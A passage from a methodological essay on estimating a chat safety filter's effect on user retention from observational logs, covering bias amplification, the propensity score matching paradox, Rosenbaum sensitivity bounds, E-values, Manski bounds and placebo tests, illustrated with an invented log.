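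Topic now contributes a bias of +10.9 points to the raw difference and intent contributes −6.3, for a total of +4.6. The raw estimate is therefore −5.4 points, about half the true effect of −10. Matching on topic removes the positive bias but slightly enlarges the negative one, so the matched estimate is −17.4, nearly twice the true effect. The error has grown from 4.6 to 7.4 points and changed direction, so an operator who relied on matching would overestimate the filter's negative effect instead of underestimating it.

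If a security topic made users more likely to return, by any amount up to about 25 points, matching on topic would make the error larger. At about 11.5 points, the two biases cancel and the raw comparison is right by coincidence. The analyst could not detect the problem from the balance checks, because topic is perfectly balanced after matching in every case.

Steiner and Kim found that in linear models, when the recorded and hidden confounders bias the estimate in opposite directions, adjusting for the recorded one always increases the total bias if the hidden confounder's bias is more than half as large as the recorded one's. If the recorded confounder has an effect of 0.95 on treatment, a hidden bias about a tenth as large is enough. Adjustment is much safer when the two biases have the same sign. If the recorded confounder's effect on treatment is 0.9, adjustment increases the total bias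 only if the hidden bias is at least 0.23 times the recorded one, and if that effect is weak, the hidden bias must be many times larger than the recorded one.

Middleton, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, divide the total bias into parts due to the hidden confounder, the omission of recorded covariates, and amplification. The first two can offset each other, in which case adjusting for the recorded covariates removes the offset. They call this "bias unmasking" and argue that it can be more insidious than amplification. Offsetting biases are plausible in filter logs because the same kind of customer can be more likely to trigger the filter and more likely to stay. Security firms, for instance, send many requests that look dangerous and may have few alternatives to the product.

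Middleton and colleagues warn that group fixed effects can also amplify bias, although many researchers consider them harmless at worst. Group fixed effects restrict a comparison to people in the same group, such as the same school or hospital. In a log from a provider with many business customers, the analyst might compare users only within the same company. This removes any differences between companies that affect whether users return. But if companies differ mainly in how strictly they have configured an optional filter, it also removes the variation in filtering least related to individual users' intentions.

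### Choosing covariates for a filter log

It helps to ask whether a covariate would help predict the outcome if there were no filter. Past activity and account age almost certainly would, because heavy users tend to return. The number of earlier blocks probably would too, because it is a sign of intent. A change of classifier version probably would not, unless something else changed at the same time.

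An analyst can't tell from the associations in the log whether topic is an instrument or a confounder. Pearl observes that both are related to treatment, to the outcome, and to the outcome among people with the same treatment. In the invented log, even if topic had no effect on returning, unfiltered security users would return about 2 points more often than unfiltered users on ordinary topics, because stricter filtering on security topics had removed more of the ill-intentioned users from the unfiltered group. An analyst who tested whether topic predicts returning in a large enough log would find a significant association and might include topic for that reason.

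Logs from before the filter existed, or from a product that doesn't use it, avoid this problem. In the invented example, such logs would show the full 20-point difference between topics. The analyst can also use them to rank covariates by how much they matter for the outcome without looking at the study's own outcomes, and so still follow the rule against choosing a matching model by its result. Old logs are less helpful if the users or the product have changed much since.

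Matching on a filter log should therefore include every variable from before the filter acted that predicts what the outcome would have been without the filter, whether directly or as a sign of intent. It should leave out variables that matter only because they change who is filtered. If it is unclear which kind a variable is, it should be included unless it predicts filtering very strongly.

| Variable | Predicts filtering | Would predict returning without the filter | Use in the score |
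|---|---|---|---|
| Account age, past activity | Somewhat | Strongly | Include |
| Topic of the request | Strongly | Usually | Include |
| Number of earlier blocks | Strongly | Probably, as a sign of intent | Include |
| Classifier version | Strongly | Hardly, if nothing else changed | Leave out |
| Filter setting chosen by a customer | Strongly | Depends on who chooses which setting | Include if customers differ |
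| Classifier's risk score | Almost completely | Probably, as a sign of intent | Estimate with and without |

Two of these need some knowledge of the product. If a new classifier arrived in the same week as a price rise, users before and after the change would have different reasons to leave, and leaving the version out of the score would mix the filter's effect with the effect of the price. Similarly, schools may choose stricter filter settings than software companies do, and their users may return less during holidays. The score would then need to include the setting, or the analyst could record the type of customer and leave the setting out.

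Measurement error complicates the choice further. An automatic labeller will often assign the wrong topic code, and matching on a noisy covariate removes only part of the bias from that covariate. It also amplifies the hidden bias less. By Steiner and Kim's formula, matching on a covariate with an effect of 0.9 on treatment multiplies the hidden bias by 5.26 if the covariate is measured perfectly, but by 2.55 if a quarter of the variation in the recorded values is noise. When the recorded and hidden biases have the same sign, noise only moves the adjusted estimate back towards the unadjusted one. When they have opposite signs, matching on a noisy covariate can give a less biased estimate than matching on an accurate one, because the recorded bias that remains offsets some of the hidden bias.

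The analyst should report the estimates from matching with and without the risk score, and how many filtered users have a match in each. A difference between the estimates doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because adding the score might have removed differences in intent, amplified the ones that remained, or exposed a bias that something else had been cancelling. The analyst has to choose between the estimates based on how the filter works, especially what else it uses when two requests have the same score.

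## Does matching also worsen balance on what is recorded?

Hidden intent biases a matched comparison because the log doesn't record it. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that even when the log is complete, matching on the propensity score can make the two groups less alike on the recorded covariates it is supposed to balance.

King and Nielsen's "Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching" assumes unconfoundedness from the start, so its results are no evidence about hidden intent in either direction, though the title could be misread as a case against any matched study with a hidden confounder. The paper suggests including every variable known to affect either the treatment or the outcome. That is reasonable under its assumption, but if intent is hidden, it brings in the variables that amplify the bias.

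### Two users with the same score

Suppose a request on a risky topic has a 30% chance of triggering the filter and an ordinary request has a 1% chance. One user opened an account yesterday and sends a single risky request. Another has had an account for three years and sends 36 ordinary requests a week. The filter has a 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%, chance of stopping at least one of those 36. Both users therefore have a propensity score of about 0.30, although they differ in topic, account age and activity, the only things the log records about them.

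Suppose also that, without the filter, 80% of established users and 30% of new users would return the next week. Comparing a filtered new user with an unfiltered established user is then very misleading. The defence of score matching is that the opposite mismatch is equally common, so the errors cancel over many pairs.

King and Nielsen compare this with two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, a coin toss decides each person's treatment. In a fully blocked experiment, the researchers pair people who have the same covariates, then toss a coin within each pair. Blocking makes the recorded covariates exactly equal, while complete randomisation makes them equal only on average. King and Nielsen cite data in which the standard errors of the two designs differed by as much as a factor of six. Matching on the score imitates the completely randomised experiment, because it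 ignores all differences between people with equal scores.

The main alternative they consider is Mahalanobis distance matching, which measures how far apart two people are on all the covariates at once:

d(i, j) = √[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)′ S⁻¹ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)]

Here S is the covariance matrix of the covariates, which adjusts for how much each one varies and how they are correlated. The new user and the established user would be far apart by this measure.

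King and Nielsen simulated 1,000 data sets with two covariates to see whether the two methods could find a blocked experiment inside a larger data set. Each data set contained 25 closely matched pairs, 50 people whose treatment was random, and 50 untreated people who resembled nobody in the treated group. They removed the worst matches one at a time. Both methods first discarded the 50 people without counterparts. After that, Mahalanobis matching removed the randomised people before the matched pairs, but score matching removed people from both groups in a mixed order.

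### Why stricter matching can make balance worse

Analysts who want closer matches usually tighten the caliper, which removes the pairs whose scores differ most. This helps as long as differences in score still reflect differences in the covariates. Once the groups are roughly balanced, the remaining pairs might differ in score by 0.01 or less. Differences that small are almost useless for identifying which pairs combine a new account with an established one, so removing more pairs is close to deleting them at random.

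Random deletion makes chance differences larger. King and Nielsen give an example in which the treated and untreated groups each contain one man and one woman. The groups are perfectly balanced on sex, but if an analyst randomly keeps one person from each, the two will be of different sexes half the time. In larger samples, the expected squared difference between the group means is inversely proportional to the sample size, so keeping a quarter of the sample doubles the typical difference.

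The same arithmetic applies to the two kinds of user with a score of 0.30. If half of them are established, the typical chance differences (one standard deviation, in either direction) are:

| Matched pairs | Gap in share of established accounts | Resulting error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
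| 25 | 14.1 points | 7.1 points |

King and Nielsen call this the propensity score matching paradox: past some point, following the method more strictly makes balance worse.

King and Nielsen worry about imbalance mainly because it gives analysts more freedom to choose a result. With 100 pairs and a 7-point gap in established accounts, the raw difference and an estimate that adjusts for account age would differ by about 3.5 points, and an analyst could report whichever looked better. If the groups had exactly the same mix of accounts, the two estimates would be the same. King and Nielsen call this variation in estimates across plausible models "model dependence". They point out that even if every model gives an unbiased estimate, always reporting the largest one produces a biased result.

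They measured the problem in 100 simulated data sets, each with 100 treated and 100 untreated people, two covariates and a true effect of 2. At each caliper, they fitted 512 regression models with different combinations of the covariates and their squares, cubes and products. Tightening the caliper at first reduced both the spread of the 512 estimates and the largest estimate. With propensity score matching, both then rose sharply as pruning continued, while with Mahalanobis matching they kept falling.

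King and Nielsen found the same pattern in published data. In a survey of 3,141 Kenyans, 1,347 of whom had taken part in a civic education programme, score matching left balance worse than in the original data, and further pruning made it worse still. In a study of sudden cuts in foreign aid, with 393 cuts in 2,627 country-years, score matching improved balance at first, but further pruning immediately worsened it. A conventional caliper of a quarter of a standard deviation worsened balance in the Kenyan data and did not improve it in the aid data. They report similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished data sets, although in a few that started out very unbalanced, pruning by score improved balance for a while.

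### Does the damage appear at ordinary calipers?

Jann (2017), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, a talk responding to an earlier draft, accepted much of the argument but thought it applied mostly to one-to-one matching without replacement, which throws away good matches. Radius matching and kernel matching don't have to delete people at random. Radius matching compares each treated person with every untreated person whose score is close enough, and kernel matching does the same but gives the closest ones more weight.

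Despite this reply, the criticism still applies to many published studies. King and Nielsen read 230 articles that applied propensity score matching to real data and found that 94% used simple one-to-one matching, some after matching exactly on a few variables.

Jann also objected that score matching resembles complete randomisation only among people with the same score. A covariate that strongly affects treatment also strongly affects the score, so matching on the score achieves much of what blocking on that covariate would. The problem is greatest for covariates that barely affect treatment, or whose effects cancel out, as those of risky topics and heavy use do in the example above.

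Jann drew samples from a Swiss census of 2.3 million working people and found that the choice of matching algorithm mattered more than the choice between the propensity score and the Mahalanobis distance. Score matching was usually a little less precise than Mahalanobis matching with the same algorithm, but kernel matching on the score was much more precise than Mahalanobis matching with a single nearest neighbour. Jann conceded that score matching leaves more room for modelling choices afterwards and that its results don't hold within subgroups, so an analyst who has matched all users has to match again among new accounts to estimate the effect on that group.

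Ripollone (2019), in *Exploration of structural and statistical biases*, looked for the paradox in two sets of American insurance claims, one covering 49,919 older people who had started taking painkillers and the other 886,996 pregnancies. He varied the number of covariates, the share of people treated and the matching algorithm, then removed the worst-matched pairs one by one. Balance was always close to its best when pruning reached the points set by common calipers, between 0.01 and 0.05 on the score. It worsened in some cases, but only with pruning beyond those points, and more noticeably when the score used many covariates.

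These results are compatible with King and Nielsen, who said that score matching helps most when the groups start far apart. Ripollone shows what can happen when the groups start close together. Suppose four treated and eight untreated people have exactly the same mix of sex and race in both groups. Everyone has a score of 1/3, so the algorithm picks four of the eight untreated people arbitrarily. Only 16 of the 70 possible choices preserve the mix, so matching makes balance worse 77% of the time.

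Filter logs probably look more like the insurance claims, since filtered and unfiltered users often ask about very different things. But an analyst who first matches exactly on topic may remove most of the imbalance, and King and Nielsen warn that pruning users by propensity score then does harm sooner. The analyst can guard against this by plotting balance against the number of users removed, as they recommend, and stopping before balance gets worse.

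### Is chance imbalance a bias?

Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, argues that the paradox is not a reason to abandon the method. If unconfoundedness holds and the score is correct, the differences between people with equal scores are random, so they make an estimate less precise but don't bias it.

The dispute is partly about how to measure balance. King and Nielsen average each person's distance to the nearest person in the other group. This average is never negative, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel, and it grows when there are fewer people to choose from. With three evenly spread covariates, for example, randomly deleting seven-eighths of the sample doubles the average distance, even though both groups still come from the same distribution. They reached essentially the same conclusions using differences in group means, but they took absolute values there too.

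Wan simulated 5,000 data sets of 1,500 people with five covariates and tried calipers from 20 standard deviations of the score's logit down to 0.0002. The Mahalanobis distance between the group means was smallest at the usual caliper of 0.2 and grew as the caliper tightened further, which reproduces the paradox. But at calipers of 0.2 and below, the signed standardised difference for one covariate averaged near zero across the data sets, and the raw difference in outcomes was nearly unbiased. The raw difference was biased at wide calipers.

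This is a good reply to the claim that chance imbalance biases an estimate whose method the analyst fixed in advance. It is less reassuring to someone with only one data set, which may be one of the bad samples, although an appropriate confidence interval allows for that. Wan is also right that reporting the largest of 512 estimates would be biased in a randomised trial. But a closely balanced sample gives an analyst fewer different estimates to choose from, so that part of the objection still partly holds. An operator with a stake in the answer should choose the outcome model before looking at any outcomes.

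Regression after matching corrects for much of the remaining imbalance. In the 100-pair example, adjusting for account type would remove the error from having too many established users in one group. Wan also tested a regression that wrongly omitted squares and interactions of the covariates. The true effect was 1, and the regression's estimates averaged 1.37 in unmatched data but were nearly unbiased after matching with a caliper of 0.2. In the Swiss simulation, adjustment removed a bias that had persisted in large samples because the score model was too simple.

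Chance imbalance is a smaller problem in large logs. *Applied comparison of large-scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* reports that score matching left none of 50,391 covariates imbalanced in the full study population, but imbalance increased as the samples became smaller. For an operator with millions of conversations, chance imbalance is mainly a concern when the analysis covers a rare topic or a small group of customers.

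### Alternatives to matching on the score

**Exact matching** removes the imbalance that King and Nielsen describe, but with many covariates few users have a match.

**Coarsened exact matching**, which King helped to develop, groups values into ranges, such as an account age of less than a month, and then matches exactly on those ranges. In the painkiller data, Ripollone found that with just 19 covariates it gave almost perfect balance but discarded about 70% of the sample. It also had the largest overall error of the four methods in every simulation based on those data. The most accurate method in most of the simulations divided people into 50 groups by propensity score and reweighted them, discarding very few.

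Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, adds that the method's name is misleading, because people in the same range can still differ. Filtered users in the "over one year" range might have older accounts than unfiltered ones, and the analyst then needs a correct regression model to adjust for the difference. Narrower ranges reduce this problem but quickly leave fewer users with a match. For 10,000 users, a common default rule divides each continuous covariate into 15 ranges, so five such covariates produce 759,375 possible combinations.

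**Mahalanobis matching** avoids ranges but can also work poorly with many covariates. In the painkiller data, matching on Ripollone's largest set of covariates left the groups less balanced than before. In the pregnancy data, which had 20 covariates, Mahalanobis matching balanced the groups much better than score matching did.

**Weighting** uses the score without pruning matched pairs, and King and Nielsen explicitly exclude it from their criticism.

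Whether the analyst reuses unfiltered users as matches may matter more than which distance they use. Sävje (2019) proved in *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* that one-to-one matching without replacement generally gives the wrong answer, even in an unlimited sample, if more than half of the people with some covariate values are treated. In the invented log, this happens on security topics. Matching with replacement, which lets the analyst reuse unfiltered users, solves the problem, but matching on the covariates instead of the score does not.

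These methods use only the recorded covariates, so none of them can balance intent directly. A slide by King and Nielsen that Jann reproduces lists unobserved covariates as balanced only "on average" in both kinds of experiment. That average balance requires random assignment, which no matching method provides.

The paradox can't arise in the invented log, because topic is the only recorded covariate and the two topics have different scores, so users with equal scores always have the same topic. Exact matching, coarsened exact matching and Mahalanobis matching, all with replacement or suitable weights, give an estimate of −17.4 points, as do score matching and weighting. The true effect is −10 points.

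## Which checks can show that hidden intent drives the result?

No check on the matched data can prove that hidden intent doesn't bias the result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions". *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (Markoulidakis, Taiyari and colleagues, 2022) agrees that no formal test exists, and lists an analysis of how much a hidden confounder could change the result as one of six steps in any such study.

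Good balance on the recorded variables doesn't rule out hidden intent either. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, recorded 25 covariates for 210 students and then let them choose between short training sessions in mathematics and vocabulary. A propensity score built only from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity balanced those four variables very well. Across all 25 covariates, however, nine had noticeably different variances in the two groups, compared with eight before any adjustment. An analyst who had recorded only the four demographic variables would have missed the imbalance in the others.

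Analysts can still calculate how strong hidden intent would have to be to overturn a result, look for traces of it in outcomes the filter could not have changed, and learn from cases where an experiment later gave the right answer.

### Rosenbaum's Γ

If unconfoundedness holds and two matched users have the same covariates, each was equally likely to be the one the filter stopped. Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis allows for a hidden variable that makes one of them more likely. Γ (gamma) is the most by which that variable may multiply the odds of being filtered within a pair:

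1/Γ ≤ (first user's odds) / (second user's odds) ≤ Γ

Given that the filter stopped exactly one of the two, the probability that it stopped the first lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). This probability is 50% when Γ = 1 and can be anything from 25% to 75% when Γ = 3.

The analyst then supposes that the filter has no effect on anyone and asks whether a hidden bias of size Γ, together with chance, could have produced the data. For a yes-or-no outcome, only the pairs in which one user returned and the other didn't are informative. Matching the invented log within topics and without replacement gives 2,500 pairs. On average, only the unfiltered user returns in 849 of them, and only the filtered user in 400. In the worst case, the hidden variable pushes every one of these 1,249 pairs as far as Γ allows towards the first result:

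| Γ | Pairs in which only the unfiltered user returns, expected in the worst case | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | below 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 749 | below 0.001 |
| 1.9 | 818 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 833 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 937 | above 0.99 |

The finding that the filter lowers the return rate therefore fails at a Γ of just over 1.9. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this threshold the "sensitivity value". The analyst reports this value, and readers judge whether a hidden variable could plausibly be that strong.

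With a safety filter, hidden intent could plausibly affect who is filtered strongly enough to explain the result. In the invented log, ill intent multiplies the odds of being filtered by about 10 on ordinary topics and by 4.6 on security topics. Even a finding that held at Γ = 3, which allows a hidden factor to triple the odds of being filtered, would not be reassuring, because the filter is designed to respond to intent and the log doesn't record it.

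A low threshold doesn't show that a finding is false. The invented filter does lower the return rate. The worst case assumes that the hidden variable favours the same result in every pair and almost determines who returns. Intent meets neither condition. In about 62% of the matched pairs, both users have the same intent, so it gives neither of them higher odds of being filtered. Many benign users also leave, and some ill-intentioned ones return. We can compare users by what they would have done without the filter. Those who would have left anyway have 1.8 times the odds of being filtered on ordinary topics, and 1.3 times on security topics, compared with those who would have returned. Both figures are below the threshold, so the finding holds, but an analyst with only the log couldn't calculate them.

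*Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) criticises the worst case for a related reason. If one person in a pair was certain to be treated, the odds ratio in that pair is infinite, even if the bias in most other pairs is modest. Filters that are nearly certain to stop some prompts will produce such pairs. The paper proposes limiting the average bias across pairs instead of the largest. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) explains that, if the treatment has no effect, the usual threshold is a 95% lower confidence limit for the largest hidden bias in any matched set. For the invented log, this means either the filter affects someone or at least one pair has a hidden bias of about 1.9 or more.

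A study of job training shows that a fragile finding can still be accurate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports that the training raised annual earnings by about $1,794 in a randomised experiment. When people from outside the experiment replaced its control group, the raw difference was −$8,506, but matching gave an estimate of $1,748. By Rosenbaum's method, the matched finding that training raised earnings fails at a Γ of only about 1.23.

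### The E-value

Γ measures only how strongly a hidden variable affects treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value, which also accounts for how strongly that variable predicts the outcome. The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio RR, one group's adjusted outcome rate divided by the other's, inverted if below 1.

Two more ratios describe the hidden confounder. The first, a, is the most by which any level of the confounder is more common in one group than in the other. The second, b, is the most by which the outcome is more common at one level of the confounder than at another. VanderWeele and Ding show that such a confounder can change the risk ratio by at most a factor of

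B = ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the answer when a and b are equal and B is just large enough to account for the whole risk ratio. Setting a = b = E and B = RR gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR

and solving for E gives

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

When a study reports a difference between two rates, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the ratio of the adjusted rates. In the invented log, these are 33.1% for filtered users and 50.4% for their matches, so the inverted ratio is 1.53 and the E-value is about 2.4. A confounder associated with both filtering and returning by a ratio of about 2.4 each could explain the entire estimate. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect, which is about 2.2 here.

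For comparison, *A First Course in Causal Inference* calculates an E-value of 20.9 for an early study in which smokers had 10.7 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a finding that breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, which had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. Large chat logs can easily produce results like this second one, since a big sample makes even a small bias statistically significant.

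The E-value is calculated entirely from the risk ratio, so critics say it adds no information. It also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. If we count users who leave instead of users who return, the rates in the invented log are 66.9% and 49.6%, and the E-value falls from 2.4 to 2.0, although the data are the same.

A reader also needs a way to judge whether 2.4 is large. One approach is to treat a recorded covariate as missing, measure how strongly it is associated with treatment and outcome, and use that as a guide to what a hidden covariate might do. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes this approach as intuitive but lacking a known formal justification. It is especially doubtful for safety filters because it assumes that the hidden variable is no stronger than the recorded ones, and account age and language may have little influence on a filter built to detect harmful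 intent.

Explaining away the whole effect is also a strict test for an operator who wants to know the effect's size. VanderWeele and Ding note that the same method can show how strong the associations must be to move an estimate to any other value. Moving the matched estimate from −17.4 points to the true −10 requires associations of only about 1.6.

#### Bias can raise the E-value

In the simulation described earlier, Barrette and colleagues found that more biased estimates tended to have larger E-values, which made them look more robust to hidden confounding. The true risk ratio was 1.07, with an E-value of 1.34. When the hidden characteristics followed the recorded one most closely, weighting gave a median risk ratio of 1.148, with an E-value of about 1.56.

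In the invented log, 43.1% of the filtered users would have returned without the filter, so the true risk ratio is 1.30 and its E-value is 1.9. Here too, hidden intent exaggerates the effect and raises the E-value to 2.4.

This follows from the formula, since the E-value rises when bias moves a risk ratio further from 1 and falls when bias moves it closer. Barrette and colleagues acknowledge that the E-value isn't meant to test for bias, and that their simulation used only one model of how people come to be treated. But their warning is relevant to anyone who reports an E-value after matching, because matching can amplify the bias that the E-value is supposed to help readers assess. They recommend basing the interpretation on what is already known about likely confounders.

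### Bounds without assumptions about intent

An analyst can also ask what the log establishes with no assumption about hidden variables at all. The filtered users returned at a rate of 33.1%. Without the filter, the rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect on them is between

33.1 − 100 = −66.9 points

and

33.1 − 0 = +33.1 points

For a yes-or-no outcome, these bounds are always 100 points apart and always include zero. Collecting more logs doesn't bring them closer together.

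The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that it becomes more powerful when combined with qualitative assumptions. If the filter never makes anyone more likely to return, the upper bound falls to zero. If filtered users would have returned no more often without the filter than unfiltered users with the same topic, the lower bound rises to the matched estimate, −17.4 points. Under both assumptions, and apart from sampling error, the effect is between −17.4 and 0 points, a range that includes the true value of −10.

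Both assumptions could be wrong. The first would be unsafe if the outcome were whether users send another message, because a filter can make some users more likely to do so. The second would fail if the filter mostly stopped loyal professionals and missed attackers who disguised their requests. But an operator can discuss these assumptions with people who know the product, which is harder to do with a claim about Γ.

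Between the matched estimate and the widest bounds, the analyst can vary a single number. Let ε be the filtered users' return rate without the filter, divided by the return rate of their matches. Unconfoundedness implies that ε = 1. The effect on the filtered, in percentage points, is

ATT = 33.1 − ε × 50.4

| ε | Effect on the filtered (points) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | −22.4 |
| 1.0 | −17.4 |
| 0.9 | −12.3 |
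| 0.8 | −7.3 |
| 0.7 | −2.2 |

The true ratio in the invented log is 0.85, and the effect would change sign only if the ratio were below about 0.66. This table is probably more useful to an operator than Γ or the E-value because it shows how the size of the effect depends on the assumption, though the operator still can't use it to determine which row is right.

### Looking for effects that cannot exist

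Sensitivity analysis shows how hidden intent could affect the result, while a falsification test checks for evidence that hidden differences are present. The test applies the same matched comparison to an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, called a negative control or placebo outcome. If the comparison still finds an "effect", something other than the treatment must have caused it.

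*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of flu vaccination among elderly people. Observational studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die or be hospitalized with pneumonia or flu. Jackson and colleagues (2006) doubted such a large benefit and looked at the period before the flu season, when a vaccine could have done little. The apparent benefit was even greater then, which suggested that the vaccinated people had been healthier to begin with.

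One check compares the matched groups on an outcome from before the filter acted. In a chat log, the closest equivalent is whether the user was active in an earlier week. Suppose that the users in the invented log had not met a filter before, and that topic and intent affected their activity in the previous week in the same way that they affect whether users return without the filter. The matched comparison would then show a difference of −7.4 points for the previous week. The filter can't have caused this difference, which in this case equals the hidden bias exactly.

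A clear difference in the earlier outcome means that the groups already differed in ways that matching on the recorded covariates didn't remove. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because it supports the estimate only if intent would have affected the earlier outcome in a similar way. A person who opens an account to carry out one attack may behave like everyone else until the week of the attack, or may have no earlier week to examine.

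The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 matched pairs instead of 3,600, the standard error for the previous week would be about 5 points, and the test would miss a true difference of 7.4 points about two times in three. An analyst should report the confidence interval for the placebo effect, since the bias may be large even when the result isn't statistically significant.

The test should also exclude users who had been blocked before, because an earlier block could have affected their activity in the previous week.

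If the groups differ in past activity, it is usually sensible to match on it, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that most studies treat earlier outcomes as confounders. But once the analyst has matched on last week's activity, balance on it can no longer be used to test for hidden differences between the groups. The analyst can instead match on activity from a month ago and test for balance on last week's, or match on both and use a different placebo outcome.

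One check is to compare filtered users with their matches on a later outcome that the filter cannot affect, such as a bank's report that the card used to open an account was stolen. If such reports are more common among the filtered users, that group probably contains more people with harmful plans.

The outcome must share the causes the analyst is worried about. In the 1950s, researchers studying smoking and lung cancer also checked whether smoking was associated with car accidents and found almost no association. *A First Course in Causal Inference* considers this weaker evidence than the vaccine test. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, but such a gene would be unlikely to cause car accidents, so the test could not have detected it. Similarly, if filtered and unfiltered users were equally likely to use dark mode, that would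 reveal almost nothing about their intentions. Disputed payments are also a poor choice, because the filter itself may affect them if blocked users dispute payments out of annoyance.

**A filter that took no action.** The analyst can also replace the treatment rather than the outcome. Researchers who study whether a mother's smoking during pregnancy affects her child sometimes look at the father's smoking too, which shares many of the same social causes but should affect the fetus less. In a filter log, the equivalent would be a period when the classifier flagged requests but the operator let them all through. If flagged users returned less often than matched unflagged users, the filter could not be the reason. This is probably the best test for hidden intent, because the flag responds to the same signals as the filter. It requires a classifier that has not changed much since, and users who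 didn't know about the flags.

Failing any of these tests is a reason to distrust the matched estimate, but subtracting the placebo difference won't necessarily correct it. Designs that use such proxies to correct an estimate need further assumptions.

Analysts often add covariates one group at a time and report how the estimate changes. In the invented example, the estimate moves from −27.1 points with no covariates to −17.4 with topic. If adding account history then moved it to −13, this would suggest that adjusting for topic alone had left important differences, and that unrecorded differences might matter too. Before drawing that conclusion, the analyst would have to rule out bias amplification and unmasking.

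If adding covariates no longer changes the estimate, the estimate may be correct, or the new covariates may all be unrelated to intent. Adding language, device and time of day to the invented log would leave the estimate at −17.4 if none of them were related to intent. The analyst should therefore pay most attention to covariates that could plausibly reveal intent, such as the wording of the prompt or the number of earlier blocks, because stability after adding fifty others is much weaker evidence that the estimate is correct.

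### What happened when experiments gave the answer

Some studies include both an experiment and observational data, so researchers can measure how much bias an adjustment removed. Shadish and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose. They randomly divided 445 students into two groups. They randomly assigned the students in one group to mathematics or vocabulary training and let those in the other, the 210 students mentioned above, choose for themselves. Students from both groups attended the same sessions and took the same test.

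In the randomised group, mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 4.01 points. Among the students who chose their training, the raw difference was 5.01 points. For vocabulary, the effect was 8.25 points in the randomised group and the raw difference was 9.00 points among those who chose. With the full set of covariates, propensity score methods removed about 58% to 96% of the bias, depending on the method and the outcome. Ordinary regression removed 84% of the bias for mathematics and 94% for vocabulary.

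The score based only on demographics removed 17% of the bias for mathematics and 30% for vocabulary. Adding covariates to that analysis changed the figures to −5% and 43%, so for mathematics the adjustment made the bias slightly worse. (These percentages are imprecise. The original biases were small, and the evidence that they differed from zero was borderline.)

The full set of covariates probably worked better because it included the students' reasons for choosing. Shadish and colleagues had asked whether the students liked mathematics and whether they preferred literature to it. Preferring literature had a correlation of 0.39 with choosing vocabulary training and was also strongly related to both test scores. Sex, age and marital status were almost unrelated to the choice, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The demographic score therefore omitted the students' motives, just as most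 chat logs omit users' motives.

#### Advertising at Facebook

Online advertising is closer to safety filtering, because an automated system decides who receives the treatment. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) studied 15 advertising campaigns that Facebook had run as randomised experiments. They also compared users who had seen each ad with eligible users who had not, using several methods to adjust for extensive data on demographics and behaviour. In half of the studies, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three across all methods. Most errors overestimated the ads' effect, but some were large underestimates.

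Gordon and colleagues then calculated how much explanatory power a missing covariate would need in order to remove the error. For some campaigns, it would need more than all the recorded covariates combined. An analyst who assumed that no hidden variable could be stronger than the recorded ones would have trusted the estimates for those campaigns.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They used deep learning to estimate the propensity scores and also tried double machine learning, a newer method that models both treatment and outcome. The table shows the median "lift", which is the percentage by which an ad increased each outcome:

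| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity score stratification | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

The better method still overstated the median effect on final steps almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues think the error came more from the data than from the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and the result depends on information that advertising platforms typically don't keep for later analysis. The 5,000 features described the users in great detail but didn't fully record why the system showed an ad to one user and not another.

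Matching on chat logs won't necessarily fail by the same amount. Advertising effects are small, so a modest bias can be several times larger than the effect. A chat log may also contain the full prompt that the filter read, which is more than Facebook kept about its auctions. Matching came close to the experimental answer in the job training study, and Young and Dillon's adjusted estimates were close for one of two outcomes at Microsoft. In both cases, researchers needed the experiment to know that the estimates were close.

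Steiner (2011) concludes that unconfoundedness is most plausible when a study has reliable measures of the outcome before treatment, or of whatever directly determines who receives treatment. Chat logs usually provide a pre-treatment measure of retention, because they record whether users returned in earlier weeks, but they don't record harm done outside the product.

The second condition is harder to meet. A provider may keep the signals its filter used, but a company that buys access to the model may have none of them, even if it has years of data on logins, message counts and subscriptions.

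## What have studies of real logs found?

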